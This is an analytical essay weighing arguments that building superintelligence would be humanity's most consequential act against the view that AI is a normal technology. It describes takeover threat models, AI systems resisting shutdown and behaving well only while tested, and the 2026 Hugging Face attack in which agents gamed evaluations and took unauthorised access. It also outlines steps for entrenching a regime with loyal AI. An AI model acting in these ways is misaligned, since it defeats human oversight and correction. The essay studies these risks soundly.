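# Superintelligence as humanity's most consequential act, and what restraint would require

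## What superintelligence is and what the claim says

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems and writing software to planning a military campaign or persuading a stranger. As of December 2026, nobody has built one. Several companies say they intend to, and some people inside and outside those companies think doing so would matter more than anything else humanity has done or could do. Others think it would be a powerful technology of a kind the world has seen before. People also disagree about the practical question of restraint, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the growth of AI capability.

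### The terms

A human-level AI could do the thinking part of most jobs about as well as a competent person, while a superintelligence would far outperform the best specialists in nearly every field. Researchers have usually treated the two as separate events with time between them. For example, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites survey work from the 2010s that put a 75% chance on superintelligence arriving within 30 years of human-level machines.

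The boundary is less clear than that suggests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes of "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks the world will probably get it if present trends hold for another year or two. The number of copies matters for the definition, because millions of copies of a system only slightly better than a good scientist, working day and night, might out-research humanity even if no single copy greatly outperformed anyone.

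Some definitions also assume part of what is in dispute. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe machine superintelligence as AI that greatly outstrips human cognition and can bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances far faster than our civilisation is used to. Anyone who accepts the second half has already granted that building it would transform the world. The three say openly that they assume this scenario rather than argue for it. The plainer definition, AI that is much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, leaves open how fast it would change anything outside a computer. Sceptics doubt that this change would be fast, so the plainer definition is fairer to argue over.

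There is no agreed measure of "greatly outperforms" either. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of a passage, its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece as if it had eight equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes this as the company's closest approximation of model IQ. Perplexity ranks models on the same text, but it does not show which human tasks a model now does better than people, and OpenAI wants to use it only alongside other evaluations.

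In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. For example, a model finds a better training method, a company uses it to train the next model, and that model finds the next improvement with less human help. Bostrom and colleagues think early superintelligent systems might quickly build better ones this way, setting off an "intelligence explosion", an idea the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965.

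Lock-in is a state of the world, good or bad, that later generations cannot change. An example would be a government with a fully automated army that obeyed every order, if no later generation could remove the people giving the orders. Amodei raises a milder version of this worry when he points out that trained human soldiers are more likely than drones to object to an unlawful command.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. An engineered plague that killed everyone would be one, and so would a worldwide tyranny that never ended, even if it killed nobody. Some forms of lock-in are therefore existential catastrophes, but a permanent and effective ban on slavery would also be lock-in, and few people would object to it.

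Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is an example of alignment failing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites it as a prominent case of AI models putting a good evaluation score above their designers' wishes. Successful alignment would still leave much unsolved. A system perfectly aligned with a dictator would serve the dictator, and OpenAI says that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible for humans to control if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

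### Four senses of "most consequential"

An act can be "consequential" whether it is good or bad. Curing ageing and starting a war that killed everyone would both qualify. The word also causes confusion because people use it for at least four different properties of an act.

Four properties can make an act consequential. The first is the size of its effects, counted in lives, wealth, suffering or years. The second is how hard those effects are to undo. The third is the difference the choice itself makes, which we can judge by comparing the world where the actor goes ahead with the world where the same actor holds back. If much the same thing happens either way, the choice made little difference, however large the effects. The fourth is power over later choices, because some acts settle who, or what, will make every decision after them.

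The first nuclear test shows how much these measures can differ. On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, under the code name Trinity. The test ranks high by the size of what followed. A bomb of the same design destroyed much of Nagasaki 24 days later, and the two superpowers later held tens of thousands of warheads. The test also ranks high on permanence, because governments cannot erase the knowledge that such a bomb works, even though they have dismantled most of those warheads.

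Trinity ranks much lower when judged by how much difference the choice to test made. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima used a simpler design, which its builders never tested in a full explosion, so cancelling Trinity would not have stopped it. The Soviet Union had its own programme and spies inside the American one, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. Without the July 1945 test, the nuclear age would very likely still have begun at nearly the same time. The test also did not give anyone control of what came later. The United States had a monopoly for four years but could not use it to stop the next country from building a bomb.

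A historian could reasonably object that Trinity is the wrong act to pick, because the decision to fund the bomb project made far more difference than one test near its end. Superintelligence raises the same problem. "Building it" could mean one final training run, a decade of investment, or a government's decision to allow either, and these may not be equally consequential.

People constantly shift between the four senses when they discuss superintelligence. Amodei calls AI one of the rare technologies that reshape the whole policy landscape, as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics and the industrial revolution reshaped economic life. This is a claim about the size of AI's effects, and it puts AI in a small class with other technologies. OpenAI worries about who will control later choices. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its own future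 by building it. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #197*, goes further on the same point. He opposes handing the future to AI, and he expects strong pressure to do so once a superintelligence exists, even an aligned one, because the known alternatives would look worse.

The comparison with the bomb is weak here because a bomb, however destructive, leaves decisions to the survivors, whereas a system that outthinks people at nearly everything could end up making the decisions itself, either by seizing control or because people kept delegating to it. If so, building superintelligence could be called humanity's most consequential act for a reason that never applied to nuclear weapons. But the argument also assumes that greater intelligence would in fact lead to control, and the size of the technology's economic effects doesn't establish this.

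### Who the actor is

Humanity does not vote on any of this. Bostrom and colleagues list states, firms, parties, individuals and non-governmental organisations among the actors with a stake, each with its own values and idea of how to divide the benefits. A handful of companies do the building, and they depend on governments for permission, electricity and access to chips.

OpenAI says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and it discusses superintelligence as something the industry is approaching, subject to limits on how far the systems should exceed people. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is named after the only product it intends to build. Anthropic's stated target is Amodei's "powerful AI". Whether that meets the definition of superintelligence depends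 on how one counts the copies.

None of the leading developers has a long lead. On 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model behind them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

That closeness limits what any one company can change by stopping. If one stopped tomorrow and its rivals reached the same point six months later than it would have, stopping would have changed only those six months and whatever followed from a different company getting there first, perhaps with less care. If all of them stopped together, with their governments' backing, they could prevent the technology's whole effect for as long as the halt lasted. So a choice that is nearly trivial for one company can be enormous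 for all of them jointly, and anyone who says that "we" face the most consequential choice in history should explain who "we" are and how that group could act.

OpenAI partly acknowledges this. It says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and calls this one of the most consequential questions of our time. The question presupposes that someone will build superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell AI, and Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq in November 2026. A ban would end the business they are planning for, while a rule that slowed every developer at once could let each of them be careful without falling behind the others. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their arguments closely, but it does not make those arguments wrong.

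### How capable systems were in late 2026

The best systems of late 2026 were superhuman at some things and below the standard of an ordinary employee at others.

The most striking result came from mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with an internal version of Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running it through several independent checkers. Anthropic had an interest in the news, which came in the week of its flotation, but the checking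 did not depend on the company's own claims. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then used some mathematics that he had not mastered. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

Results across many tasks look less even. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. On the original chart, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November, adding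 much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. For instance, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would mark a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on 26 October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. That is a share of the marks on a scoring sheet, so it does not mean the models can do two-thirds of the job. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and still none of the six met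 the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one research group is a small sample, but the tasks are real, whereas many benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam blames that preference for forecasts that far exceed what AI does inside companies.

None of these systems is a superintelligence by the definition above, because "essentially all cognitive tasks" includes tasks that require a lot of judgment. How long this will remain true is much less clear, and it depends heavily on whether AI is now speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that it is, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

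### The two questions and the positions on them

Some people think building superintelligence would matter more than anything else humanity could do, because a superintelligence could end humanity or take over every later decision. Others think AI is like other powerful technologies, and that its effects will spread only as fast as factories, laws and habits change, leaving people time to correct mistakes.

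The second question, what to do, has drawn three answers. One is a conditional prohibition, which would ban building superintelligence until stated conditions are met. The best-known version is a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for the ban to stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures on the statement soon after its release.

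Supporters of pacing want development to continue at a limited rate, so that safety work and public decision-making can keep up. Amodei now advocates this, and OpenAI has made a similar proposal, under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

The third answer is to build soon. Its supporters argue that waiting does harm, much of it to people already alive. Bostrom and colleagues, who do not themselves argue for haste, explain that superintelligence might lead before long to medicine that frees people from ageing, so anyone who cares a great deal about their own survival, or their family's, has reason to care whether it arrives in time.

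## The case that no other act matters as much

The argument that building a superintelligence would matter more than anything else people could do is about sixty years old. Its premises are that a machine that thinks better than people will also design better machines, that the resulting systems will end up with more power than humanity, and that whoever or whatever holds that power will be able to keep it. Someone could accept the first premise and still doubt that better machines would lead to that power, or that the power would last.

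### Good's argument

I. J. Good had worked beside Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, and he wanted thinking machines soon. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." With its unstated starting point filled in, his argument runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
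2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine could design a better machine than people can, which means a better one than itself, since people designed it.
4. Its successors could do the same, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

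Good was too optimistic about the timing of premise 1. Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that Good expected the machine by 2000. Premise 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows if "better" means more intelligent.

Good's argument doesn't fully support step 4, because even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first redesign adds 10% to a system's ability, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Ability keeps rising, but it levels off about 21% above where it began. If every redesign instead adds 10%, fifty of them multiply the starting ability by more than a hundred. Chalmers describes a case where each generation of machines also works twice as fast as the one before, so design cycles take two years, then one, then six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … is 4, so on paper there would be infinitely many generations within four years. Physics rules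 that out, though Chalmers doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limit. Which pattern AI research follows is an empirical question, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the odds of a self-accelerating software loop at roughly even.

Chalmers also says each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention. So even a sound version of Good's argument doesn't make the explosion inevitable, because people might decide to stop it.

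People who quote Good tend to drop the proviso in step 5, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The proviso relies on the machine to explain how to control it, but nobody should trust that explanation unless the machine is already under control. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good said the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1998 he was gloomier. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should have been "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover. He had changed his mind about whether the invention would save people or kill them, but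 he considered it a major one both times.

Turing made an early prediction of a machine takeover in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that destroyed its machines for fear that they would supplant people. Turing did not describe how the machines would take control. In another remark from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he instead imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though we would still feel "greatly humbled".

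### Bostrom's steps from intelligence to lasting control

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) tries to supply the reasoning that Turing's "therefore" left out. It starts with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. Humans are weaker than gorillas, but a modest advantage in general intelligence let humans develop language, technology and complex societies. That advantage grew as each generation built on the last. Bostrom thinks our fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way if it surpassed us in general intelligence.

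Bostrom then asks how quickly a machine could pull ahead. Software has advantages over brains because its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. He models the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the effort that goes into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to make the system smarter). The effort grows slowly while human engineers supply it, but after the point he calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it. If the effort then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when the difficulty stays constant, but only linearly when the difficulty rises as fast as intelligence does.

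A project that got through the fast phase before its rivals might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. What it did with that lead would depend on its goals. Bostrom's argument about those goals relies on two claims, which Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system as intelligent as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. The grass-counting system, for example, would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't count grass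 while it was off.

Bostrom thinks people may get only one attempt at building a superintelligence with the right goals, because one with the wrong goals would resist correction and would be better at resisting than people would be at correcting it. Testing might not help much, because a system that understood its situation would behave well until it was strong enough not to need to.

Bostrom took seriously the possibility that one project would leave all the others behind. This step in the argument has held up worst, because the leading developers of late 2026 are close together. A fast enough intelligence explosion could still make a lead of weeks decisive, but the conclusion then depends heavily on that speed. Brundage came away convinced that the possibility deserved serious research, but less sure that it was what Bostrom calls the "essential task of our age".

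### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more confident. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. They want an international ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model scores well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the model's goals off those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares say its goals will be only loosely related to the training target. Their main analogy is evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes and produced creatures that like sweet food, invented calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. Nobody could have predicted sucralose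 from the training target. They argue that a superintelligence with comparably odd desires would have no reason to keep people alive, would have a use for the energy and matter that people need, and would win a conflict over those resources.

The book also makes its own version of the single-attempt argument. Engineers normally learn from failures, but some machines, such as space probes, can't be repaired after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is similar, because every alignment method will have been tested on systems too weak to take over and will then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

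The book relies less on runaway self-improvement than Yudkowsky's earlier work did. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, started from Good's intelligence explosion. In the book, being much smarter than people is enough to make a system dangerous, however it got that way.

The step most open to attack is the inference that a system whose goals differed from the ones we wanted would leave no room for us. Humans have treated gorillas badly, but some also pay to protect them. A system that controlled enormous resources and cared about people even slightly could keep everyone comfortable with a tiny fraction of those resources. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that caring about people in a way people would welcome is a very specific preference, and that almost nothing else a mind could want is best served by having healthy, free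 humans around. That makes a good outcome by accident unlikely, but it doesn't show that deliberate training would fail to instil even a small amount of concern. Developers can inspect and retrain a model many times, and nothing comparable happened during human evolution. So the argument supports a serious risk of disaster much better than it supports near-certainty.

### Does intelligence bring power?

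The weakest step in all these versions is the one from intelligence to power. The cleverest people alive do not run the world. Physicists at Los Alamos built the atomic bomb, but politicians and generals decided what to do with it. Power comes from armies, money, law and other people's willingness to obey, and excelling at every intellectual test does not directly provide any of these.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, makes a related objection that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. He argues that there is therefore no single place to improve it, and he can't see how one project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher Brundage also cites, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance faster, which would weaken the case for Bostrom's crossover. Yoshua Bengio,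 a pioneer of modern machine learning, suggested in 2015 that complexity might grow so quickly that artificial and human intelligence would run into the same limit. He has since become one of the best-known scientists warning of AI catastrophe.

The gorilla comparison is a weaker reply than it looks. A lone human without tools has no power over gorillas. Humans gained that power through cooperation and knowledge built up over thousands of generations, so we can learn little from the comparison about a single isolated AI system, however intelligent. It is more relevant to a huge population of AI systems that work together, share what they learn and have access to the world's computers, which is roughly what the companies are planning. The agents behind the 2026 attack on Hugging Face got into another company's systems, which is a form of power, though far short of governing people.

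MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical limits on drug trials and high-energy physics experiments would still hold research back even if thinking became abundant. But they argue that abundant thinking would also lead to better-designed experiments, more use of existing data and good simulations in some fields. This is plausible for chemistry but harder to believe for politics, where testing an idea requires observing how several million people behave.

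The best reply to the objection is that people could hand power to AI systems without being defeated by them. If companies that let AI systems make their decisions outcompete those that don't, others will follow, and the same could be true of armies and ministries. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as a gradual and voluntary loss of influence, in which no single handover looks decisive. But people would have many chances to notice what was happening and refuse, unlike in Bostrom's fast scenario. So greater intelligence makes a transfer of power likely only if institutions allow it or competition forces it on them.

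### Lock-in, even if nobody dies

MacAskill, who once doubted that ours was an unusually influential time in history, now argues that building superintelligence could determine the future even if alignment works. He and Moorhouse reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, with humanity losing control if it fails and having its remaining problems solved if it succeeds.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" bases its case partly on pace. It argues that AI systems doing research would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while human deliberation would speed up far less. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier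 course. An intelligence explosion might require many decisions that serious in quick succession.

Some of those decisions could be very hard to reverse, such as giving one ruler a loyal automated army. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill for the research group where both men work, sets out how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
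2. Give that AI authority over the military and police robots.
3. Store copies of it in several places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time and have it check that the working versions haven't drifted.

The last step would be like consulting James Madison about what the American constitution means. Death has limited every tyrant so far, but it would not limit a digital copy of one. The first entrenchment doesn't have to be permanent. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of secure rule turns into a longer one. For example, a government that was secure for ten years could spend them developing the means to stay secure for the next hundred.

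MacAskill uses "lock-in" loosely, to mean an event that greatly narrows how things are likely to turn out, even if the rulers could change course but never do. On this definition, he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be. He expects most of that reduction to come from something other than extinction or AI takeover. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he also puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three.

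History gives good reason for doubt, since many empires and churches have claimed to be permanent and nearly everything has kept changing. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but eventually stops. He thinks the main causes of past change were death, new inventions and outside enemies, and that advanced technology could remove all of them. His argument is about what might become possible, and the figure of a third is his own judgment.

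This argument is also in tension with the one from Yudkowsky and Soares. A regime can enforce its constitution through loyal AI only if it has solved alignment. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the dictator's robot army won't be loyal to him either. The two arguments therefore cover different cases, one in which alignment fails and one in which it works, and together they are stronger than either is alone. They leave out the case in which alignment works and power stays spread among many people who can still change their minds. In that case, superintelligence would be a very large event but perhaps not a decisive one.

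### Rival acts

Agriculture and the industrial revolution have already had enormous effects, while superintelligence has had none. The case that superintelligence matters more therefore rests on a forecast, which could be wrong. Bostrom measures the two earlier changes by how long it took human productive capacity to grow enough to feed another million people at subsistence level. In early prehistory, this took about a million years. By 5000 BC, after farming had spread, it took two centuries. The modern world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes.

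Agriculture and industry changed nearly everything, but they are weaker candidates when judged by how much difference a choice made, and it is odd to call either an act. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently over thousands of years, so no farmer could have prevented it. Historians still debate whether industrialisation would have started elsewhere if it hadn't started in Britain.

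On this measure, the strongest rivals to building superintelligence are deliberately starting an all-out nuclear war and releasing an engineered plague. If a leader who could start such a war decides against it, the war probably doesn't happen. Building superintelligence ranks higher only as a joint choice by all the capable developers and their governments, because if one company stopped, its rivals would continue.

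Nuclear war differs from the plague in how permanent the damage could be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full exchange with today's arsenals, so there would probably be survivors to rebuild. An engineered pathogen could in principle kill everyone, but MacAskill thinks even extinction might not leave our part of the cosmos empty forever. If people died out but other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle the region at about half. If both chances are exactly half, the region has a quarter chance (½ × ½) of staying empty. The loss to the distant future would then be only a quarter of what it first appears, if the replacements were as good as we would have been. This estimate rests on guesses about aliens,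 and it doesn't make the deaths themselves any less bad. After an AI takeover, the machines would still be there, so how bad it was for the long run would depend on what their civilisation was like.

Founding a world government is the closest rival in power over later choices, since such a government could decide what everyone else may do, including whether anyone builds a superintelligence. If it came first, founding it might matter more than building superintelligence. But past governments have all been open to revolt, conquest or decay, and a world government would need something like MacAskill's enforcement machinery to be sure of avoiding them. He and Moorhouse also think an intelligence explosion would make a world government more likely, either because one country outgrew all the rest or because the major powers agreed to one to manage the change. They expect it to raise the danger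 from engineered pathogens and larger nuclear arsenals too. Superintelligence might therefore cause some of the events that rival it in importance. Conversely, Chalmers counts nuclear war among the disasters that could prevent superintelligence.

So superintelligence has its strongest claim on power over later choices, while on permanence it ties with any other act that could kill everyone.

### Putting numbers on the difference

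Ranking these acts by their expected effects requires probabilities. An act's expected effect is the difference between the chance of a permanent catastrophe if someone does it and the chance if nobody does, multiplied by what the catastrophe would destroy.

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 6 from all causes combined. If the loss is the same in each case, the expected loss from AI is three times that from engineered pandemics and a hundred times that from nuclear war. These estimates are one person's careful judgments, and he made them before ChatGPT existed.

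Ord's 1 in 10 is the overall chance, which includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose for illustration that there is a 50% chance someone builds it this century. The risk if someone does is then 20%. The other dangers in Ord's total come to 1/6 − 1/10, or about 7%. Assume, generously, that a superintelligence that turned out well would remove all of those. Building it would then raise the risk by about 13 percentage points, from 7% to 20%. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, that increase would mean about a billion expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

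If the risk from building is 2% instead of 20%, building lowers the total risk by nearly five points and saves almost 400 million lives in expectation. Good's two opinions, from 1965 and 1998, differ in the same way. People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten can agree that the decision is enormous and still disagree about whether to build. Even one company's choice could matter a great deal, since a withdrawal that lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation.

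Surveys don't settle which number is right. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among 1,321 people was 5%. It asked a different group about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the median among 661 people was 10%. The second question describes a narrower event, so its probability should be lower. The median was instead twice as high, which suggests that many respondents had no settled figure in mind and were reacting to the wording.

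Other groups give much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, was 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, which excludes a permanent tyranny and most kinds of disempowerment. That explains part of the gap with AI Impacts, but not the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters, who answered the same question.

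In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals about their attitudes to risk instead of their probability estimates. He found that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in Bostrom's argument. Most of them evidently worry about catastrophe without having examined one of the main arguments for expecting it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

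## The case that it is one powerful technology among others

Most people who reject the claim that building superintelligence would be humanity's most consequential act still expect AI to change a great deal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known version of this view, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, even though both transformed society. They object to utopians and doomsayers alike for treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

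### Slow adoption

The argument starts from the delay between inventing a method that works and society changing because of it. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides this delay into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early users do simple things with them, like making small apps for themselves, and much later people reorganise how they live and work. Each stage has its own pace, and a breakthrough in invention does little to speed up the later ones.

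Electric motors are the standard example of a technology whose benefits came slowly. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor in the 1890s gained little. The large gains came decades later, once owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building and the work to suit. Hospitals have a good reason of their own to adopt new tools slowly, since mistakes can harm patients. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the American health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers who checked it in a hospital found that it had missed about two-thirds of the cases.

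AI companies are a difficult case for this argument. A company that wants its models to do AI research has no patients to protect, and its staff can change their routines within weeks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. So adoption could be slow in almost every other industry and still be fast in the one where it would speed up AI development.

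### Intelligence and control

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that control passes automatically to whoever is more intelligent. *AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They reason that human power comes more from tools and institutions than from brains. They see AI as another tool that makes its users more capable as it improves.

They expect people to keep control through ordinary engineering, such as restricting what a system can access, recording what it does, and building in automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They think a growing share of human work will be this kind of supervision. They also expect organisations to give a system responsibility gradually, since few would put it in charge of anything important before it had done well on smaller tasks.

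Careful organisations do behave like this. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 took access that nobody had given them. And as Bostrom pointed out, a trial period proves little about a system that can detect that it is on trial. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that there are only a few real-world mental tasks in which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess, and the list has since grown. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of a runaway process but already sees "narrow superintelligence" emerging in formal mathematics.

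Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified, in a companion guide of September 2025, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later, they wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a much stronger general system, that such a system would not be normal if built and deployed soon, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Their remaining disagreement is largely factual and concerns how likely any of this is in the near future.

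### Is our time likely to be the special one?

Another objection does not depend on AI. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during the hinge of history. In his 2020 paper *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill argued that any one period, including ours, is unlikely to be the most influential. He counts one period as more influential than another if someone who cares about the long-run future would rather give money, for immediate use, to a like-minded person in the first period than in the second.

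Suppose humanity's whole career, past and future, divides into a million periods, and exactly one of them is the most influential. If we start by treating all periods alike, the chance that it is ours is one in a million. Evidence then changes the odds by the rule

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor,

where the Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if ours is the most influential period than if it isn't. Reaching even odds takes a factor of about a million, and reaching 10% takes about 110,000. For comparison, on one standard upper bound, a clinical trial that just reaches the usual significance level (p = 0.05) supplies a factor of at most 2.5, and a trial with p = 0.001 at most 53. Three independent trials of the stronger kind multiply to about 150,000, which would bring the probability to only 13%.

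But low starting probabilities are often easy to overcome. Someone who reads a winning lottery number in the newspaper is right to believe it, although that number had perhaps one chance in ten million of being drawn. Only one of the million periods can contain the building of the first superintelligence. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that this event marks the most influential period, whenever it happens, and a 10% chance that it happens in ours, must give our period at least a 5% chance of being the most influential, which is fifty thousand times the starting figure. Anyone who wants to keep the low number has to say which of the two estimates is wrong. MacAskill can answer that such a low starting probability is a reason to distrust the reasoning behind those estimates, since people in many ages have had impressive arguments that theirs was the decisive one.

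He also argues that people centuries ago knew too little to steer the long-run future well, and would have done better to pass their resources on to later generations who understood more. Our successors may say the same about us.

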